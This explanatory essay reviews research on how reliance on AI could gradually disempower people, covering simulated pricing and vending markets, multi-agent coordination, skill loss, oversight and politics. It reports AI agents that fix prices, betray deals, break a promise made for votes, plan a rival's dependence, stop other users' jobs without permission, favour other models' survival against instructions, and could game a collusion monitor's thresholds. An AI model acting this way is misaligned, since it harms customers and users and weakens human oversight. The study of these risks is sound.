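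To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where buyers also had preferences between products. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with summaries lowered prices the most. Making the agent choose a range of prices instead of one had little effect. They ran each variation only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

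They also tested whether a seller would gain by switching to a language model. Most older pricing algorithms eventually settle near the competitive price, but those that learn only from their own sales are slow. Markets made up entirely of these slower algorithms took a median of about 600,000 rounds to settle, or 68 years at one price change an hour. Language-model agents that saw only summaries exploited this slowness, taking 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting.

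Buyers gain from this too, since the agent wins by charging less. But the profit gives other sellers a reason to adopt language models, and the effect on buyers then depends on how sellers set up the models. The agent's advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's prices. One of these algorithms priced just below an agent that saw the full record, and the algorithm took 71% of the profit. The experiment somewhat supports the claim that competition moves decisions to AI, but a firm might keep its customers with cheaper and simpler software.

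Simple software can also help raise prices. In one run, an agent with the full record faced a program that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every round without a sale. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. The two then split the sales, so the program kept raising its price, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed.

### Whether anyone would punish a price cut

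High prices don't prove that agents have formed a cartel, because a cartel also needs its members to punish price cuts. At the monopoly price in the experiment that Garra repeated, a seller that cuts its price by 10% while its rival does nothing earns about 20% more that round. If the rival never reacts, the seller keeps earning more, and a more alert seller would soon bring prices down. If the rival matches the cut from the next round on, both earn about 7% less per round than before the cut, and the first seller's gain is gone after three more rounds.

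Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether AI agents punish a rival for cutting its price. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared its rival's next prices in the two versions. Of nine language-model agents prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the cut. It lowered its own price by about as much, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have lowered it by about a third as much. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs.

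Many of the other agents followed crude rules. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, as if the market had switched currency. This should not affect how sellers compete, but in six of seven cases the agents' prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels. The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their actions. Several wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

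Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices against different opponents. A model that trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed amount to its costs and ignore its rival. One that trained against a program that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, because the program would copy any cut. One that trained against a program that often cheated by cutting prices learned to match the cuts. When they paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 50% more than competitive profits. But only the pair that had learned to match price cuts punished them, and only in four of nine training runs.

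A regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not tell these two pairs apart, although they call for different remedies. If the agents don't punish price cuts, a single seller can break the high price by undercutting it, and buyers gain. If the agents do punish cuts, a small competitor that lowers its price may start a price war it can't afford. Deshpande and Jacobson showed that their agents could have competed, but not that they would have punished a firm that did. Some of the high prices in earlier experiments may therefore be easier to break than they seem.

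This is only partly reassuring, because the models Tran and Yu trained were tiny by current standards, and the one prompted agent that punished price cuts was also one of the most capable they tested. They didn't test GPT-4, so they can't rule out that the agents Fish and co-authors studied enforced their prices.

### When agents can talk to each other

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location and try to end with as much money as possible. Unlike the pricing agents above, which could communicate only through their prices, these agents can propose deals to one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later version still joined price cartels, but less often.

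The trend did not continue with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only one of three models in the Arena to start price collusion, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The example shows that an agent told only to make money can plan to make others dependent on it, though a firm run by people might try the same thing.

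The agents' price-fixing agreements often broke down. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up a cent of its 65-cent margin to attract its rivals' customers.

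Opus 5 was the least reliable partner, breaking 11 truces while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

These agents quickly conspired against customers and just as quickly betrayed one another, much as one would expect of agents that care only about their own balance. That fits Drexler's hope that conspiracies among AIs will be hard to sustain. But an agent that betrays the others by charging $2.14 does little for buyers unless the others respond with deeper cuts. AIs also may not always treat one another as rivals. Research at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found that models sometimes favour the survival of other models against their instructions.

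### Trade that nobody planned

Critch's production web assumes that automated companies will find reasons to trade with one another. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would trade without being told to or being assigned roles as buyers or sellers. They put six agents in each simulated world for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost three a day plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Solving a cybersecurity puzzle gave an agent 14, 22 or 34 units, but only three puzzles were available each day.

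In one world without puzzles, the agents exchanged messages and elected leaders but never gave each other anything. In 12 worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers. On 34 occasions, the recipient couldn't have paid the next day's charge without the transfer, and 30 of those recipients were still active after it. Some agents made loans, and others traded votes for work.

In half of these worlds, the election winner decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, agents held the same elections, but a program handed out the puzzles at random. In one world where the winner had control, an agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the puzzles to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it." Inequality was higher where leaders had control, partly because they gave themselves more of the puzzles. But those worlds also had fewer days when no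 agent got a puzzle, and the longest any agent went without one was shorter.

Zhang and Shang then changed four worlds so that running out of energy had no effect. Agents made only one transfer, down from 41 in comparable worlds, but kept competing for control of the puzzles. When Zhang and Shang instead removed the instruction to survive, agents helped each other about as much as they had with it. The transfers seem to have been driven by the consequences of running out rather than the wording of the instructions.

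The experiment supports Critch's assumption that AIs can develop economic relations without anyone designing them, but it was far from a production web. People wrote the rules, supplied the puzzles and gave the agents energy in exchange for answers. Across the 12 worlds, the agents earned a total of 944 units, enough to keep six agents running for less than three days per world. The average agent lasted about 11 days. Trade among the agents redistributed a small income from outside but could not replace it.

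### One agent each or one for everyone

Agents can also fail people without trying to exploit anyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served all the users. The users competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or appointments at a clinic, but sensible compromises were available. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could send messages.

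| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers waiting to release code | Value of released code, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients at a full clinic | Cases in which both patients got an appointment | 84% | 71% |

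At the clinic, booking an urgent patient meant moving someone with a routine appointment and finding that person another time. Opus 5's agents often had all the information they needed but still offered the urgent patient a later day. Under the shared computing budget, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average four to seven times per run.

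More communication didn't always help. Teams sharing the computing budget achieved almost nothing without messages, but Opus 5's agents at the clinic did better without them (81%) than with them (about 70%). The clinic agents could still read shared notes about patients, which may have been enough communication.

The failures were easy to fix. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's. Under the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the single agent once they had a leader instructed to put the most valuable work first.

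This bears on the dispute between Christiano and Critch about whether obedient AIs would negotiate solutions to shared problems. The agents worked for their users but left them worse off as a group, as Critch would expect. However, they failed mainly because nobody had made priorities clear, and they did well once somebody had, which favours Christiano. The experimenters could fix the problem easily because they could give every agent the same instructions. Competing firms drawing on one aquifer would first have to agree on a leader or on whose needs come first.

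A single agent for everyone is not always better either. If one agent set prices for every seller in a market, it would be a perfect cartel, because no rival could undercut it. Shoppers therefore need sellers' agents not to coordinate, even though patients at a clinic want their own agents to do so.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several ways to stop agents from colluding. The rows below come from different markets and use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

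| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Written ban on collusion | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | 44% |
| Public rules with penalties | Severe collusion in 50% of runs | 6% |
| Warning that someone is monitoring the market | Price 17% above competitive level | 7% above |
| Deductions from profit that grow with overcharging | Price 17% above competitive level | 2% above |
| A new seller with random prices | Price 17% above competitive level | 4% below |
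| Two largest of five firms forced to compete | Price 12% to 32% above competitive level | About competitive |

The first two rows come from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who ran 90 simulations under each set of rules. The simulated firms tended to divide the market, each taking one of two products. A written ban made little difference, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Under the public rules, a program checked the firms' output every round. It first warned firms, then fined them 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and could suspend them from the market. Firms could also earn back good standing. As in Hendrycks' example of the illegal deal, such rules deter a firm only if the expected penalty outweighs the extra profit from colluding. The program issued 427 fines over the 90 runs, so the rules didn't work through the threat of penalties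 alone.

The result may look better than it is. Two of the signs that triggered penalties, how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were, also determined the collusion score. Agents could therefore have improved their score by avoiding those signs while keeping buyers' costs high in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of that was fines, so the fall doesn't show how much buyers saved.

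Garra tested the next three remedies with the version of the instructions that led to high prices. The deductions worked even though nobody told the agents about them. The agents saw only that their profits were lower after high prices, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a regulator. A penalty can therefore change an agent's behaviour even if the agent neither understands the law nor cares about it.

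The new seller had the largest effect even though it chose its prices at random, around the old competitive level. Some of the drop came from the ordinary competition that a third seller brings, so Garra compared prices with a lower benchmark of about $1.38, and they fell below that too. In a real market, though, someone would have to pay for a seller that doesn't try to make a profit, and prices that are too low can drive out honest firms.

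Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the agents of the largest firms with programs that chose the most profitable output given the other firms' output in the previous round. When they did this to the two largest firms, which together held 60% of the market, the remaining agents also moved towards competitive output. So a regulator might need to control only a few firms. But it would have to know their costs and customers' demand well enough to calculate how much they should produce, and firms would have a strong incentive to mislead it.

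Limiting the data that agents receive would need less supervision. This approach follows from the findings of Keppo and colleagues and of Bichler and colleagues. Keppo and colleagues also point to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information sharing among competitors. Private data on rivals' sales or contracts is a good target for such limits. Posted prices are harder to hide, because if shoppers can compare two shops' prices, each shop can usually see the other's too.

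The remedies that worked against overcharging rely on an authority outside the market that can detect and penalize it. Their success is evidence that agents respond to enforcement, but it leaves open whether enforcement will exist.

### What simulated markets can show

In a simulated market, researchers can go back to an earlier point, change one thing, such as adding a sentence to an agent's notes, and run it again with everything else the same. They can't do this in a real market. These experiments are therefore good evidence that AI sellers can reach high prices without instructions to collude, and that details such as visible rival prices can cause this. But they are a poor guide to how often it will happen, because real firms choose their own models, instructions and data.

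The experiments also had few runs. In Garra's test without a remedy, all seven runs with the profit-protecting instructions ended above the competitive price, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were only 65%. Deshpande and Jacobson ran each of their five-firm markets three times. Many of the best-known results also come from GPT-4, and far more capable models are now available. The newer models may collude better, compete better or obey the law more reliably. Successive Claude models had an uneven record in the Arena, so there is little reason to assume steady progress in any direction.

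The larger problem is that the simulations leave out the ways people could lose power or resist losing it. In the pricing experiments, buyers are a formula that turns prices into sales. They can't complain, sue, vote or go to a seller that still employs people, and they can't lose their jobs. The firms don't reinvest their profits, buy one another or use the money to influence politicians. A few hundred rounds can show whether prices rise, but the route to disempowerment depends on gains that accumulate over years and weaken people's ability to respond.

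If AI agents colluded to raise prices, the extra profit would go to firms with human owners, not to the AIs. Money would move from customers to shareholders, which would make it harder for people without shares to keep their economic influence.

Experiments with real people can fill some of these gaps. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace in its San Francisco office where AI agents negotiated for both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part with $100 each. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy, which belongings they would sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Because the buyers were real people rather than formulas, they could say whether they liked what their agents had bought. But they worked for an AI company and had little money at stake, and a week is too short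 for anyone to become dependent on an agent.

Records of real prices would be the best test. Language-model pricing is too new to have produced enough public data, according to Keppo and colleagues, but they cite a study of older pricing software. In that study, Assad and co-authors (2024) found that profit margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. A single nearby seller without it could therefore protect customers from high prices, until that seller adopted it too.

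## How reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse

A shop that starts using pricing software can usually go back to setting its own prices, because the owner still remembers how. Going back is harder once that owner has sold the shop, nobody on the staff has ever set a price, and a competitor next door changes its prices every minute. The shop then depends on the software, but that doesn't necessarily mean the new owner has lost power.

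### When dependence becomes disempowerment

In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, few of whom had another source of electricity. Engineers restored most of the supply within a couple of days. Investigators traced the failure to power lines in Ohio that had touched overgrown trees, and to an alarm system that had stopped working without the operators noticing. Two years later, Congress made the industry's voluntary reliability standards compulsory, which changed how companies ran the grid even though people depended on it as much as before.

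Dependence on a system leaves people without power when they have no substitute for it, nobody understands it well enough to tell why it failed, and nobody can change the terms on which it serves them. If any one of these conditions doesn't hold, people keep some influence. Households have no real substitute for the grid, so they rely on engineers to understand it and regulators to set its terms. A firm that doesn't understand its AI purchasing agent can still buy a different one. But a regulator who can't tell why a system failed may order useless changes, and customers who can't leave have little to bargain with.

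### How dependence feeds itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about national security, but a short passage describes how people could lose all these protections without deciding to give them up. It describes a cycle in which using AI creates a need for more AI.

Reliance on AI starts to become hard to reverse when AI sets the pace of business. Suppose a supermarket chain's planners revise its delivery schedule once a day, while a rival's AI revises its schedule every minute and suppliers' AI agents reply at once. Soon the chain's planners can't read all the messages from suppliers, so the chain needs AI just to deal with other companies' AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to start by writing emails, then supervise departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complex for any person. People who try to oversee these systems along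 the way only find that they are too slow to do it.

A retail chain might use AI to plan its deliveries. Its human planners then retire or move to other work, and after ten years nobody at the chain has ever drawn up a schedule. If deliveries always arrive just in time, the chain can also sell its warehouses. Switching off the AI would then empty the shelves within days, even if the old planners came back.

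Hendrycks and colleagues compare the resulting reliance on AI to reliance on power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and conclude that people become "passengers in an autonomous economy". The comparison is less gloomy than they intend, because people reformed the grid after the 2003 blackout without having to shut it off. Being unable to shut a system off matters most when people have no other way to control it. The passage also contains no data on how fast the cycle proceeds.

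### Why no date looks right for stopping

The last step of the cycle is easier to see as a comparison. People should stop relying on a system when:

*cost of stopping < expected cost of continuing*

In this invented example, a country is deciding whether to stop relying on an AI system. It compares the losses from stopping, including disruption and the benefits it would give up, with the harm it expects from continuing to rely on a system it controls less and less. It measures both as a percentage of one year's output.

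| Year | Cost of stopping now | Expected cost of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | Continue |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | Continue |
| 10 | 50% | 30% | Continue |

The country makes the better choice every time, given what it expects. By year 10, it expects to lose 30% and wishes it had stopped at the start, when it would have lost 2%, but stopping in year 10 would leave it even worse off.

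Regret of this kind requires a mistake or a conflict of interest. The country in this example would have stopped in year 0 if it had foreseen the 30% loss and cared about all of it, but it underestimated the harm. A government that foresaw the loss might also have waited if it cared only about its own term in office. If a twentieth of the harm fell within that term, the government would have compared a 1.5% loss with the 2% cost of stopping.

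A country loses even more by giving up AI if its rivals keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be outmatched by those that kept it. If half of the 50% loss in year 10 came from falling behind other countries, each country would lose 25% if they all stopped together, and stopping would be worthwhile.

Some programmers are already reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When it began a second experiment that August, more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed held back some tasks from the experiment for the same reason. One developer compared working the old way to crossing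 a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably explains some of the refusals. In the new data, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates are consistent with no gain. The true gain may be much larger, because the data left out the keenest AI users and the tasks best suited to AI. Whatever the true gain, people decide whether to stop using AI by what they expect to lose. These developers expected to lose a lot, even though AI had been slowing such developers down less than a year earlier.

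### What people hand over in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were giving up their judgement to an AI assistant. They used Claude models to screen and grade 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The possible grades were none, mild, moderate and severe, and over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

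The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly graded the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for evidence that it had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude wrote.

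| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Evidence that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Evidence that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day the first rate would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The other two are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

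The study doesn't measure whether people could manage without AI. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude lost skills that don't affect a person's beliefs, values or actions. Their example is someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Excluding such skills makes sense for their question, but they matter to whether reliance on AI can be reversed, because that person would be lost if the satellites failed.

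Situational disempowerment potential also does not measure economic influence. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development, even though software is where firms have delegated most to AI. A programmer could delegate an entire program to AI without showing any sign of situational disempowerment, so the low rates are not evidence that economic dependence is low.

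### Whether professionals lose their skills

Much of the debate about skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they still did without AI in the three months after.

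AI may not have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients also differed between the two periods. It adds that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

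A Norwegian trial continued to follow doctors after their AI assistance was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
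| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. To reconcile the two studies, Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' skills may have slipped only temporarily, because they were still using AI with some patients when they examined others without it. If so, doctors at a hospital that gave up AI would soon regain their skills.

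But the AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial is also too small to rule out a decline, since its margin of error allows for a fall in their results from 28% to about 23%.

In other tasks, people have done worse unaided after only minutes of using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people worked on fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone tried three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the rest. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first part, and AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank, with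 71% solved by those who had used AI and 77% by the rest.

In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

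People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues think people who get instant answers come to expect them and stop persisting. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. Giving up sooner is a different problem from a surgeon or pilot losing a skill over several years, and is probably easier to reverse.

Reliance on AI may be harder to reverse among beginners than among veterans. A firm that gives up AI can ask its veterans to relearn what they once knew, but people who never learned the work would have to learn it for the first time. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 people new to a programming task. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors, and they did not work significantly faster.

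*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of irreversible dependence and fits it to data from four fields. It estimates that pilots' skills fade slowly and exam knowledge fades quickly. But the model has an adjustable forgetting rate for each field, so it could match almost any single decline. The fit therefore isn't evidence that the losses become irreversible.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

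Lost skills matter most in the people who are supposed to catch an agent's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the better a system works, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

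AI agents make human review harder because they produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also fear that developers will mistake approvals from inattentive reviewers for signs of good work and train new agents on those approvals. Suppose a tired reviewer approves 20% of flawed plans when the summary includes doubts, and 60% when it sounds confident. Training on these approvals would favour confident summaries even if the plans were equally bad, making flaws even harder for reviewers to notice.

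In response to objections, the researchers argue that learning to judge search results may not prepare people for agents, because an agent acts by itself instead of leaving the person to act on what it finds. Better explanations would help, but reviewers lack the attention needed to read them. Developers who hope better alignment will make oversight unnecessary still need attentive raters if they train on human ratings.

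The argument about attention is convincing, but most of the evidence for lasting decline in skill comes from people who used AI to do a task. Few studies have followed people whose job is to check an agent, so the claim that checking itself erodes their skills is still partly a guess. The training loop is also a prediction, since nobody has yet shown it happening in a working product.

### Whether people would stop trying

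People could keep all their skills and still lose interest in using them. If AI provided their income and made most decisions, they might stop voting, campaigning or joining organizations long before they lost the right to do so. Nobody has lived like that yet. Partial comparisons include retirees, who have an income without working, and people who were given money unconditionally in experiments.

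Atalay, Staneva and Zhu (2026) found in *Integration or Isolation?* that retirement in Australia raised a score of social involvement by about half a standard deviation, or roughly four points on a scale from 12 to 72. They used changes in the pension age to separate the effect of retiring from the effect of being the kind of person who retires early. The score counts contacting politicians and taking part in political groups, but also chatting with neighbours and phoning relatives, so the rise may have little to do with politics.

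*The Impact of Retirement on Volunteering Frequency* (Grunwald, Damman and Henkens, 2019) is a three-year study of Dutch workers in their early sixties. The share who volunteered every week rose from about 18% to 36% among those who retired and did not change among those who kept working. *Retired but not Withdrawn* (Laferrère) also found more volunteering and club activity among European retirees, but little effect on political or community involvement.

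In urban China, by contrast, Xue, Ye and Rocco (2026) found in *Retirement and Social Capital* that people who retired at the compulsory age grew closer to their families but became less likely to belong to formal organisations and less trusting of strangers, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation each. The fall in membership may not reflect apathy, because the organisations include trade unions, which people often leave when they leave their jobs. But workers replaced by AI would lose the influence they had through their unions in the same way.

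*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports an experiment that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The money had no effect on political participation. In interviews in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, people who avoided politics blamed its hostility or said they had no time or energy for it. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments didn't change how often parents voted, but made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults.

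So free time and free money alone don't seem to make people passive. This is only moderately reassuring, because $12,000 a year for three years is rarely enough for anyone to stop working for good, and today's retirees formed their political habits during decades of work. They also have pensions, which they can defend by voting. A generation that had never worked, and saw that voting changed nothing, might reasonably give up. Its passivity would then result from losing power, but would also make that power harder to regain.

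The studies of AI users are more worrying. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study skipped problems they might have solved, and users in Sharma and colleagues' study liked the conversations in which they risked handing over their judgement to AI. If people become passive, it may be because they are used to asking AI what to do rather than because they have nothing to do.

### Keeping a way back

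In the example above, the country was trapped because the cost of stopping grew faster than the harm from continuing. Suppose it had spent 0.2% of a year's output annually on skills and backup systems, and this had kept the cost of stopping in year 10 at 20% instead of 50%. Including the 2% spent on backup over ten years, it could have stopped for 22% and avoided the 30% loss. The backup would have been useful even if the country never stopped, because a supplier can impose worse terms on a customer who can't afford to leave.

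To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test the people who review it. A reviewer who catches only eight out of 20 needs a break or more training. These tests monitor employees closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results against staff. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that sonographers learn to scan and interpret images unaided, so that they can carry on when a tool is unavailable or wrong. It finds no direct evidence yet of skill loss in that profession.

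Small changes in how people use AI may also help. In an experiment described in *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had to adopt AI text in a writing task reasoned worse without AI 20 minutes later than people who had not used it. Those who first had to commit to their own position did not reason worse. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts. Users may also resist this requirement, since early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests they dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

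Even skilled planners could not take over the supermarket chain's network after AI had redesigned it every minute for ten years. A realistic manual fallback would be a much simpler service, such as fixed weekly deliveries of 200 basic goods, with enough warehouses to hold a week's stock. The chain could run one region this way for a few days each year. It would learn what it would lose by stopping the AI, and some of its staff would know how to run the fallback.

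Using several AI suppliers protects the chain if one of them fails or raises its prices, provided the chain keeps its records in a form another system can read. But three agents built on the same model may fail together. A chain that can switch between AIs still depends on AI, so it also needs the manual fallback.

All of this costs money that a careless rival saves. If the chain normally earns a profit of 3% of sales and spare warehouses cost 1% of sales, it gives up a third of its profit to prepare for something that may never happen. Competition will therefore tend to remove fallbacks, just as it removes human review, unless customers pay for them or a law requires every chain to have them. Banks also compete hard, but they all keep capital to cover possible losses because regulators require it.

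## Whether governments and voters would step in

The most obvious objection to this scenario is that people would see it coming and vote to stop it. A government could require every firm to keep human reviewers and fallbacks that work without AI, much as it requires banks to keep capital, and it could tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs. Arbel and colleagues give roughly this answer to the worry that companies run by AIs would gradually push people aside. They argue that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could share the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income.

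History gives some reason to think governments would step in. Early British factories made small children work 12 hours a day or more, and Parliament eventually restricted this even though the factory owners were rich and most of the children's parents couldn't vote. Gradual disempowerment is also no longer an obscure idea, since CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought it to a mass audience in October 2026.

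*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more sceptical. It points out that countries with free elections and a free press also have great inequalities of wealth and influence. It argues that such states are meant to work this way, because their constitutions protect property from majorities. That is partly true, but constitutions can change. The United States needed an amendment to tax incomes properly, and ratified one in 1913.

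### How economic losses could weaken voters

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who lose economic power would lose political power with it. Money is the most familiar link between the two. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies $20 billion a year and be worth $150 a year to each of 200 million adults. The adults would gain $30 billion a year in total, more than the companies would lose. But no single adult would have a reason to spend more than $150 a year fighting for the rule, while the companies could spend billions fighting against it. If the companies won, they would have more money to spend on the next fight.

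Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing laws and attitudes to smoking. The industry delayed regulation for a long time, but many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places, even though the industry was still rich.

Governments also have a financial interest in their citizens. Suppose a government pays $10,000 for a course that raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $50,000. At a 30% tax rate, it gets back $15,000, more than it spent. If AI has made the skill almost worthless and the course adds only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500. It may still pay for the course because voters insist, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

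As a last resort against a bad government, soldiers can disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out their instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and armies would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grow. AI systems might also supply much of the news and advice that voters use to form their opinions.

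In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson adds a reason to expect trouble even if elections continue as before. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to work in person. In the twentieth century, technology created many networking jobs, and the educated middle class that filled them may have helped democracy to spread. AI threatens those jobs in particular, so far fewer people could end up directing large organisations.

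Paying people an income from AI profits would solve the economic problem but could make the political one worse. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive. If citizens depend on government payments instead, the government has leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare then depends on the state continuing to act in their interest.

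These links are plausible, but a vicious circle can stop by itself. If each point of influence that people lose causes a further loss, which causes another, the total is:

*total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − further loss per point lost)*

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that people's losses of influence reinforce one another, but they don't estimate how strongly. That strength can determine whether people lose some of their influence or all of it. Nobody can measure influence precisely, but suppose people start with 100 points of it and lose 10. They lose 20 points in all if each lost point leads to the loss of another half a point, and all 100 if it leads to the loss of another 0.9.

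### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that depend little on their citizens' work, such as oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources often have slower growth and more poverty than their neighbours, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think one cause is that a government with oil money has little reason to build schools or listen to taxpayers. They expect AI profits to have the same effect on governments everywhere.

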